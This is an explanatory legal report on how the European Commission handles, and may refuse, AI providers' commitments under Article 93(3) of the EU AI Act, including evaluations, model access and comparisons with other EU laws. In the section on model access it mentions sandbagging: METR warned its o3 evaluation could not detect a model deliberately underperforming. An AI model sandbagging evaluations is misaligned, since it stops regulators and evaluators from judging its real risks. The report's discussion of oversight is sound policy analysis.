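# What happens when the European Commission rejects an AI provider's commitments under the EU AI Act

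## What are commitments under the AI Act, and who decides on them?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. It covers AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and the large models that many such systems run on. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes enforcement as a hybrid because the member states share the work with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission alone enforces the rules for the large models.

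If the Commission is worried about the risks of one of the most capable AI models, it can require the provider to reduce them. Before that happens, the provider can offer measures of its own, which Article 93(3) of the Act calls "commitments". The Commission can then make these commitments legally binding and close the matter. The Act has no rule on what happens if the Commission finds them inadequate. As of 6 December 2026, there is no public case of a provider offering commitments under this article, or of the Commission accepting or refusing them, so most of the answer has to come from the legal texts and from practice under similar EU laws.

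### Models, providers and systemic risk

Under the Act, an AI model differs from an AI system. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the model is the trained network that produces its answers.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Models still in research or prototyping do not count. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb in July 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the rule, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point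 operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites a model that only increases the resolution of images, which is too narrow to qualify.

The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not it charges for the model, and wherever it has its headquarters. Offering the model through a download, a cloud service or an app counts as placing it on the market. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, roughly when the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

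Under the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. The threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve.

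Whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold, or will exceed it, must notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest. The provider can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk, though Paul, Weiss note that the burden of proof is on the provider and that pointing to safeguards is not enough. A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification by promising safeguards,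 but they matter later, when the Commission assesses whether the provider is managing the risk properly.

### The duties and their enforcement

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and cooperate with the Commission. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

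*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The duty to mitigate matters most for commitments, because a provider offers mitigation measures under Article 93(3).

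These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now its powers mainly affect providers of newer models.

Article 88, in the copy that activeMind.legal publishes, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce this part of the Act. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model provider, but they cannot act themselves. The legislators' stated reason, in the European Commission's text of *Recital 162*, was to make the best use of expertise at EU level. The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity for these purposes, since Article 3 defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The AI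 Office's staff will therefore talk to the provider and assess its offer, but the Commission legally decides whether to accept it.

### Three uses of one word

"Commitments" has at least three meanings in discussions of the AI Act, and the legal consequences differ a great deal.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its measures are also called commitments. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

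Signing is voluntary, and the benefit is mostly convenience. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the European Commission says that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and according to Paul, Weiss they may face more requests for information. But the Code is not a strict safe harbour. Its text, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference guide to the Act, includes the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking a commitment in the Code therefore doesn't seem to be an automatic breach of the Act either. The Commission would still have to show that the provider had failed in a legal duty.

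Voluntary political pledges are weaker still. One example is the AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as a voluntary initiative inviting companies to comply with the Act's key obligations. Such a pledge may affect a company's reputation, but the Commission cannot make it binding under Article 93(3) unless the company offers it again in the way that article requires.

The rest of this report deals with commitments under Article 93(3). A provider offers them to address a specific risk in a particular case, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

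### Article 93(3), phrase by phrase

The provision is part of *Article 93*, which covers the Commission's power to request measures. Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's text, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Paragraph 2 allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests any measures. Paragraph 3 deals with commitments and sets limits in nearly every phrase.

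The provider has to make the offer "during the structured dialogue". Under paragraph 2, the AI Office "may" open this dialogue, so the wording gives a provider no right to one. A provider can write to the Commission at any time, but an offer made outside the dialogue has no consequence under paragraph 3.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that the AI Office has been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 and regards them as its first tool of choice. These dialogues began before the Article 93 powers applied, and the Commission presents the formal powers as an option for when such talks are not enough. A promise made in a technical compliance dialogue is therefore probably not an offer under Article 93(3), unless the AI Office has also opened a structured dialogue. The Commission has not said where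 one kind of dialogue ends and the other starts.

Only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" can offer commitments under paragraph 3, although paragraph 2 allows a structured dialogue with the provider of any general-purpose model. A company whose model falls below the systemic-risk category can still take part in the dialogue and promise changes. The Commission may be satisfied and take no further action, but it has no power under paragraph 3 to make that promise binding.

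Under paragraph 3, the provider "offers" commitments. The Commission can hint at what it wants, and presumably will in a dialogue, but it cannot use that paragraph to impose commitments. To dictate the measures, it has to use paragraph 1.

The offer must concern "mitigation measures to address a systemic risk at Union level". A plan to restrict a dangerous capability or tighten safeguards against misuse would fit. A promise to publish an overdue summary of training content would not, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words, because it would repair a breach of Article 53 without mitigating any systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation measures under paragraph 1 only if its own evaluation of the model has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Paragraph 3 has no such condition, so a provider could offer commitments before the Commission has finished,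 or even started, an evaluation.

The Commission "may, by decision," accept commitments. The word "may" means it has a choice, though how much discretion it has is a separate question. A decision in EU law is a formal act that binds whoever it is addressed to, so an informal letter from the AI Office would not be enough. Paragraph 3 gives no other body a vote and does not require the Commission to consult national authorities or outside experts first.

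When the Commission accepts an offer, it makes "those commitments" binding. On a natural reading, this means the commitments the provider offered, not a stricter version the Commission would have preferred. The Commission also declares that there are "no further grounds for action", which ends the matter for the risk in question. The paragraph does not require the Commission to find that the provider broke the law. It sets no time limit on the commitments and does not list circumstances in which the Commission could reopen the case.

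### What changed in July 2026, and what did not

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation did not change Article 93, Articles 51 to 55 or the dates for general-purpose models. It simplified the procedure for codes of practice, and its preamble confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give signatories no presumption of conformity.

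The larger change is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same group. Exceptions include systems in critical infrastructure and certain systems that police forces, banks and courts use. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model will therefore often answer to the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot.

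The legislators wrote a separate commitments procedure, Article 75b, for those systems. It resembles Article 93(3) but is broader and more detailed. The company can offer commitments to comply with any relevant part of the Act, and the AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. If the AI Office considers that the commitments cannot ensure effective compliance, it must reject them in a reasoned decision when it concludes the proceedings. Article 93(3) has none of these rules. An offer about a model and an offer about the chatbot built on it could therefore follow different procedures, even when the same officials are dealing with the same company.

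### The possible steps in a case

A case about a model with systemic risk could follow the steps below, though the Commission does not have to take every one. The structured dialogue is optional, and the Future of Life Institute interprets the Act as allowing the Commission to fine a provider for an infringement without first requesting measures.

1. A concern reaches the AI Office. It may come from the office's own monitoring, from a national authority, or from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can issue a formal alert. Companies that build on the model can also complain, and the Commission opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) on 31 July.
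2. The AI Office raises the concern with the provider in a technical compliance dialogue.
3. The Commission requests documents and information, and may carry out its own evaluation of the model.
4. The AI Office opens a structured dialogue, and the provider offers commitments.
5. The Commission makes the commitments binding and closes the matter, or it declines to do so.
6. If it declines, it may request measures under Article 93(1).
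7. It may open formal proceedings under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. It must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes any fine.
8. The provider may challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts, where the law allows it.

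## How does an investigation of a systemic-risk model proceed?

Much of an investigation can happen before the Commission opens the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. Article 5(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to use its powers over model providers at this stage, so it can request documents, test the model and discuss commitments. The Implementing Regulation does not require it to tell the public about any of these steps.

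### What can start an investigation

The AI Office can begin an investigation on its own initiative. Article 89, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, allows it to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. A company that signed the Code of Practice and then departed from it could therefore face questions.

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have the right to complain that the model's provider has infringed the Act. A complaint must give reasons, name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned. The European Commission accepts complaints in any official EU language. Its complaint form covers only Articles 53 to 55, and the complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider.

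The Commission says it will treat complaints confidentially, but complainants cannot stay anonymous. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a Future of Life Institute submission, Uuk (2026) warned that this could deter them. A downstream provider often depends commercially on the company it would be complaining about, and that company could respond by worsening its access, raising its prices or ending the service. Uuk asked for a rule making complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information", but has no specific rule on complainants. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

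Warnings about systemic risk are perhaps more likely to come from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under the European Commission's *Article 90* text, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit.

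National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on the market comply with the law, can also ask the Commission to act. Article 88, in activeMind.legal's copy, allows this where it is "necessary and proportionate" to help with their tasks, so a general worry about a model is probably not enough. A more typical case would be an authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75* text, that authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

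None of these routes requires the Commission to investigate the model's provider. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected infringement, but only for the AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Article 88 sets no equivalent deadline for models.

### Requests for documents and information

The European Commission's least intrusive formal power is to request information. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. For a model with systemic risk, this could include records of the provider's testing and risk assessments. The Commission may also request additional information if it is necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

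The request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- what information the Commission requires
- the period for supplying it
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information. The panel must substantiate the need, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The information could help the panel decide whether a suspicion justifies an alert.

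The Commission sets the deadline case by case, and Article 13 of its regulation requires it to consider all the interests involved, including the provider's right to be heard. A provider can ask for more time, but must do so before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and the Commission can fine a provider that withholds it. By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human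 direction’*).

### Evaluations

Documents mostly show what the provider knows and has chosen to record. In an evaluation, the Commission examines the model for itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office must first consult the Board, and it may then evaluate a model on either of these grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
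- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The AI Office has to try requesting documents and information first when it checks compliance, but not when it investigates a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to investigate systemic risk as following an alert, but the words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office can also act without one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164* lists information requests, evaluations and requests for measures in that order, but doesn't say that the Commission must always follow it.

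A Commission request for access to the model must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the period for granting access, and the fines for not providing it. A request for information also needs a purpose, but no separate statement of reasons.

Under Article 92, the Commission "may" request access to the model, so an evaluation does not seem to require such access in every case. The AI Office could presumably test a publicly available version and combine the results with the provider's documents. How much it could learn that way would depend on the risk.

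### Three structured dialogues

The AI Office can open a structured dialogue at three points in an investigation.

| Provision | The dialogue comes before | Purpose stated in the Act | Can the Commission make commitments binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91(2) | A request for information | None | No |
| Article 92(7) | A request for access to the model | To learn about internal testing, safeguards and steps already taken to reduce systemic risks | No |
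| Article 93(2) | A request for measures | None | Yes, if they address a systemic risk at EU level |

In the European Commission's text, Article 93(3) refers only to the dialogue under Article 93(2), which a provider could overlook. The talks before model access are about safeguards, so a company might well respond to the AI Office's questions by promising better ones. The AI Office could take that promise into account, but the Commission could not make it binding under Article 93(3), and ignoring it would not count as refusing commitments under that paragraph.

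In practice the three sets of talks may be hard to tell apart, because the same officials and engineers could attend all of them and the Act does not prevent the AI Office from holding them together. A dialogue under Article 93 only has to take place before the Commission requests measures, so it could come before a request for information. A provider that wants a commitment decision would be wise to get the AI Office to confirm in writing that the talks fall under Article 93(2).

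### What access the Commission can demand

For access to a model, Article 92(3) of the Act lists only application programming interfaces (APIs), source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation adds detail by requiring a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many queries it can handle), without which a provider could grant access too slow to be useful.

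The Commission can ask for several kinds of access:

- **APIs**, through which software sends queries to the model and receives its answers, much as a business customer's software would
- **source code**, the programs behind the model
- **model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves
- **hosting infrastructure**, the computers and software on which the model runs
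- **system state**, which the Commission may inspect and modify while it interacts with the model.

The regulation also mentions "internal access" without defining it, and allows access at every level the provider gives its own employees. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

The main argument for going beyond an API is that outputs alone can mislead. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed without the evaluators noticing. Access to the weights or internal state would give the Commission's evaluators more ways to look for such behaviour, though they could still miss it.

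Uuk also wanted the regulation to cover versions of a model without its safety mitigations. Testing the model with and without these mitigations shows how much risk they remove, which would be useful to know when a provider offers new ones. The final text does not mention such versions, but the rule on employee-level access would probably cover them if the provider's employees can use them.

By contrast, CCIA Europe (2026), an industry association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to the access proposed in the draft regulation that the Commission published on 12 March 2026. It called this access "unlimited" and clearly disproportionate. It wanted API access to be the preferred method, with clear limits on deeper access because weights and source code are extremely sensitive trade secrets. It also said that employee-level access went far beyond the standards in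 similar EU laws, and asked the Commission to treat any access to a model as a last resort.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports a narrower complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. The group argued that if the standard for access is whatever employees can see, it will differ from one provider to the next. It proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead.

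The final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a limit absent from PPC Land's account of the draft. Otherwise the Commission conceded little, keeping all the forms of access and giving APIs no priority. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft seemed to imply an open-ended list, and the final wording is explicitly open-ended, since access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have.

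The final text also doesn't make access a last resort. This matters less for compliance evaluations, because Article 92 already requires the AI Office to find the information gathered under Article 91 insufficient. For systemic risks, CCIA Europe was asking for a condition that the Act doesn't contain. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92(3) seems broad enough to cover access to weights, although CCIA Europe argues more broadly that the regulation goes further than the article allows. A provider could still argue that a particular demand was excessive for the evaluation.

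### Disabled logging and live data

Providers normally log who uses their models and what those users do. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this rule because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

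CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the provision on switching off logs. Providers of systemic-risk models have a legal duty to protect the models against attack, and logs help show who has had access and whether something has gone wrong. Switching off the logs might also breach data protection or financial rules that other authorities enforce. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments and confidentiality commitments instead, which would keep the logs running.

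This seems to be one of its stronger points, since an evaluator's account with access to the weights would be an attractive target for attackers. The Commission kept its power to make providers disable logging measures, but softened the draft's "disable and remove" to "disable". The draft already included the condition that this must be necessary. A provider could therefore propose a secure environment and argue that disabling its logs is unnecessary, but the Commission does not have to agree.

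When a provider shares information through an API in real time or nearly so, the Commission defines the method and duration. CCIA Europe objected that providers would have no chance to suggest secure alternatives, and this objection had more success. Under the final Article 14(4), the Commission "may" invite the provider to propose other methods before it decides, but it is not required to consult the provider, as CCIA Europe had wanted it to be.

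### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can investigate with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. Under Article 4 of the Commission's regulation, the Commission normally finds these experts through a call for expressions of interest that sets out the selection criteria. It can use the call to create a standing list and later choose experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules.

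The experts must be independent of AI providers. When assessing this under Article 3, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources. It must also consider earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. Each expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

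Uuk considered the draft criteria too weak and compared them with those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk accepted that there are few qualified AI evaluators and proposed lenient rules on past ties until August 2028, but also asked for published declarations of interest and a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment. The Commission added the duty to declare interests, but the regulation does not require the declarations to be published or ban later employment.

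CCIA Europe was more worried about leaks and about experts with ties to a provider's competitors. It asked for providers to have a formal right to object to an expert. The final regulation allows providers to submit "reasoned observations", and the Commission may end an appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. That is a high bar, and the Commission does not have to end the appointment even if a provider meets it. The rule also refers to experts already appointed, so providers apparently have no right to comment before an appointment.

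The association wanted strict, verified security requirements for experts and a duty to delete data when their contracts end. The final text requires the Commission to assess an expert's security protocols before the appointment, and the expert must commit to maintaining them. It also applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts, requiring adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer needed. The final text does less to address CCIA Europe's fear that one expert could examine several rival companies' models. The Commission now considers earlier evaluations when it assesses an expert's independence, but they do not rule the expert out.

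CCIA Europe also opposed appointing members of the scientific panel as evaluators. A panel member could vote for an alert about a model and then help decide whether the alert was justified, which might look biased. But CCIA Europe's claim that the Act does not give the panel this task is hard to reconcile with Article 92(2), which expressly allows the Commission to appoint evaluators from the panel. The Commission kept the option, and it could avoid most of the impartiality problem by not choosing members who had worked on the alert, though neither text requires that.

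### Why the evaluation matters if an offer fails

If the Commission refuses a provider's offer of commitments, it may want to order mitigation measures itself. Article 93(1)(b) allows this only if an evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern".

The Act does not define "serious" or "substantiated". In their ordinary meaning, these words require the possible harm to be grave and the Commission to have evidence for it. This is a higher standard than the "reason to suspect" that allows the scientific panel to issue an alert. An alert, a complaint or a worrying document from the provider can lead to an evaluation, but on the wording of Article 93 none of them can replace it.

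Suppose a provider offers stricter filters to stop people using its model for cyberattacks, and the Commission thinks they are too weak. If the AI Office has already evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can refuse the offer and move quickly to an order. Without an evaluation, the AI Office must first consult the Board and examine the model, and the Commission may need to request access and appoint experts. It is hard to say how long this would take, because the final regulation does not include the rules Uuk requested on the length of evaluations. During the evaluation, the Commission would have to rely on powers for which Article 93 does not expressly require one, such as restricting the model's availability.

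A provider has less reason to improve a weak offer of commitments if it knows the AI Office has not evaluated its model. The AI Office therefore has good reason to start an evaluation before the dialogue on commitments, or at least alongside it. It also has reason to follow the procedure carefully, because a provider contesting a later order could point to a failure to consult the Board or to an expert's conflict of interest.

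The provider may not know exactly what the evaluation found. Articles 2 to 4 of the Implementing Regulation do not require the Commission to share the results, and under Article 8 a provider cannot see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings in formal proceedings. During the dialogue, the provider may have to rely on what the AI Office chooses to tell it, which makes it harder to design commitments that meet the Commission's concerns. The public may learn even less, because the final regulation does not require the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, although Uuk asked for this.

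## Can the Commission refuse an offer, and must it say why?

The Commission can refuse an offer of commitments, because Article 93(3) allows it to accept them but does not require it to, even if they would fully address the risk. It is less clear whether the Commission must explain a refusal. The AI Act does not require a separate decision rejecting the offer, but the Commission will probably have to give reasons if it then orders other measures.

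### What Article 93(3) leaves out

In the European Commission's text, Article 93(3) is a single sentence. It contains no:

- test of whether an offer is adequate
- deadline for the Commission's answer
- duty to consult third parties, such as companies that build on the model
- limit on how often a provider can revise its offer
- formal act by which the Commission rejects an offer.

The lack of a test probably matters most. The measures must "address" a systemic risk, which could mean removing it or slightly reducing it, so the Commission has to decide how much reduction is enough.

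Because there is no deadline for an answer, a provider could wait months. The Commission risks little by delaying, because under Article 10 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, normally up to a total of ten years. A provider can keep revising its offer while the dialogue lasts, but it has no right to a second attempt once the AI Office ends the talks.

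A refusal could take several forms. An official could tell the provider in a meeting that its offer is too weak, or the Commission could send a formal letter. The Commission could also request measures under Article 93(1) without mentioning the offer.

The Implementing Regulation doesn't fill these gaps. It mentions commitments only in Article 6(2), which allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if, among other things, a provider breaches binding commitments. The Commission adopted the regulation under powers that cover evaluations and fines, so it was not an obvious place for rules on refused offers, and little can be inferred from their absence.

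### How other EU laws deal with refusal

Three other EU laws use similar wording to let the Commission make a company's commitments binding, but they differ in what they require when it refuses them.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, has the clearest rule on rejecting commitments. Under Article 71, a very large online platform or search engine can offer commitments during formal proceedings. If the Commission considers them "unable to ensure effective compliance", it "shall reject those commitments in a reasoned decision when concluding the proceedings". The company must therefore be given reasons, but they may come only at the end, so it could spend months not knowing exactly why its offer failed.

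The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 25 of the DMA, in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, allows commitments only in proceedings under Article 18, on systematic non-compliance. If the Commission considers that the commitments cannot ensure effective compliance, it must explain in the decision that ends the proceedings why it did not make them binding. It must consult a committee of member states before it accepts commitments. Under Article 34, in the European Union's text, it must also give the gatekeeper at least 14 days to comment on its preliminary findings.

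The oldest of the three is *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which governs how the Commission enforces the bans on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. Under Article 9, the Commission can accept commitments if it intends to order a company to end an infringement and has set out its concerns in a preliminary assessment. Before accepting them, it must publish a summary of the case and the main content of the commitments, and give outsiders at least a month to comment (Article 27(4)). It must also consult a committee of national competition authorities.

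These consultation duties apply only when the Commission intends to accept an offer. If it dislikes an offer from the start, it can decline it without publishing anything, and the regulation has no rule on rejection. Article 27(1) gives companies a right to comment before several kinds of decision, but not before a decision under Article 9.

| Law | When a company can make an offer | Whom the Commission must consult before accepting | What the provision requires if it refuses |
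|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93(3) | During a structured dialogue, before a request for measures | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| DSA, Article 71 | During formal proceedings | Nobody, under Article 71 itself | Rejection in a reasoned decision when the proceedings end |
| DMA, Article 25 | During proceedings on systematic non-compliance | A committee of member states | Reasons in the decision that ends the proceedings |
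| Regulation 1/2003, Articles 9 and 27(4) | In response to a preliminary assessment | Interested third parties and a committee of national competition authorities | Nothing specific |

The legislators arguably left a duty to give reasons out of Article 93(3) deliberately. They had written one into the DSA and the DMA in 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act. In July 2026 they wrote one into Article 75b for certain AI systems, in much the same words as the DSA, and left Article 93 unchanged. A court would therefore be unlikely to read Article 93(3) as requiring a separate, reasoned decision to reject an offer.

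However, another possible explanation is that the DSA and DMA rules apply to formal proceedings, which end in a decision that is a natural place to give reasons. A structured dialogue has no formal end, so a rule copied from the DSA would have had no decision to apply to. The 2026 amendments were also mostly about AI systems, so the legislators may not have considered changing Article 93.

On either explanation, it seems safe to infer that the Commission can refuse an offer without adopting a rejection decision, and that an unanswered offer never becomes binding by default, since acceptance requires a decision. But it does not follow that the Commission can refuse for any reason or that it never has to explain itself, because the general duties in the EU treaties apply even where a particular law does not repeat them.

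### How much freedom the Court of Justice allows

The leading case on the Commission's freedom to accept or refuse commitments is *European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2010. De Beers and Alrosa, the world's largest and second-largest suppliers of rough diamonds, had agreed that Alrosa would sell De Beers $800 million of diamonds a year for five years. The Commission opened one case against both companies over the agreement and another against De Beers alone for possible abuse of its dominant position.

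The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-441/07 P Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010) summarises what followed. In December 2004 the companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million by 2010 and cap them there, but the Commission did not accept the offer. In January 2006 De Beers alone offered to stop buying from Alrosa from 2009, and the Commission made that offer binding four weeks later.

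Alrosa, which was about to lose a major customer, challenged the decision in court. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, annulled it in 2007. It found that a complete ban on trade between the companies was manifestly disproportionate and that the Commission had not respected Alrosa's right to comment on De Beers's offer. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2010.

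The Court held that the Commission has "a wide discretion" to accept or refuse commitments. The Commission must check that the commitments address the concerns it has expressed, and that the companies have not offered less burdensome ones that would also do so adequately. It does not have to look for less burdensome solutions itself, but it must take third parties' interests into account. The courts can intervene only if the Commission's assessment is manifestly wrong.

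The Court reasoned that a company offering commitments knowingly accepts that they may go further than anything the Commission could impose, and in return avoids a finding of infringement and a possible fine. It also held that the Commission did not have to justify rejecting the joint offer or suggest that Alrosa submit a new one.

Cengiz (2011) argued that the ruling's standard of review was overly deferential and gave too little protection against a misuse of powers. Gerard (2010), in *Alrosa, negotiated procedures and the procedural economy/due process conundrum*, found some of the General Court's reasoning excessive but preferred its approach because it had tried to fill a "legal black hole" in the parties' procedural rights. He also pointed out that the Court of Justice had dismissed Alrosa's action in just four paragraphs. Despite these criticisms, the General Court was still citing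 the ruling in 2022.

Much of the reasoning in *Alrosa* applies to the AI Act. Article 93(3) of the Act and Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 both provide that the Commission "may" make commitments binding "by decision", and neither requires it to find an infringement first. An AI provider that offers commitments therefore makes a similar bargain to a company that offers them under Article 9. The Court also refused to let judges replace the Commission's view of "complex economic circumstances" with their own. It would probably take the same approach to whether a safeguard makes an AI model less dangerous, which is at least as technical a question.

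Competition law is a less useful guide to whether an offer is adequate. There, the Commission sets out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, and the Court measured the commitments against those concerns. Article 93(3) of the AI Act requires no such document. If the AI Office has not clearly explained its concerns, the provider cannot know what to offer, and a court would have little to measure a refusal against. A court might therefore expect the Commission to state its concerns during the dialogue, although the Act doesn't expressly require this.

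It is also unclear how far the Court's statement about justifying a rejection would apply under the AI Act. Alrosa was challenging the Commission's acceptance of another company's offer, and was only an interested third party in that case. An AI provider whose own offer is rejected has a stronger claim to an explanation. However, Alrosa had helped make the joint offer that the Commission rejected, so the ruling is not only about third parties. There is little to go on, but the Commission's wide discretion seems likely to carry over to the AI Act, while its freedom to refuse without giving reasons seems less certain.

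### The general duties that still apply

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law under which the EU may not impose a greater burden than its aim requires. A refusal imposes no new burden by itself, so the principle matters more for what the Commission does next. Article 93(1) allows it to request measures only "where necessary and appropriate". If a provider has already offered something milder that would deal with the risk, the Commission would struggle to show that a harsher measure is necessary. A detailed written offer can therefore help a provider later, even if the Commission refuses it.

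*Alrosa* also suggests that, under the principle, if a provider proposes two packages that would both adequately address the Commission's concerns, the Commission should not make the more burdensome one binding. A provider could therefore protect itself by proposing alternatives.

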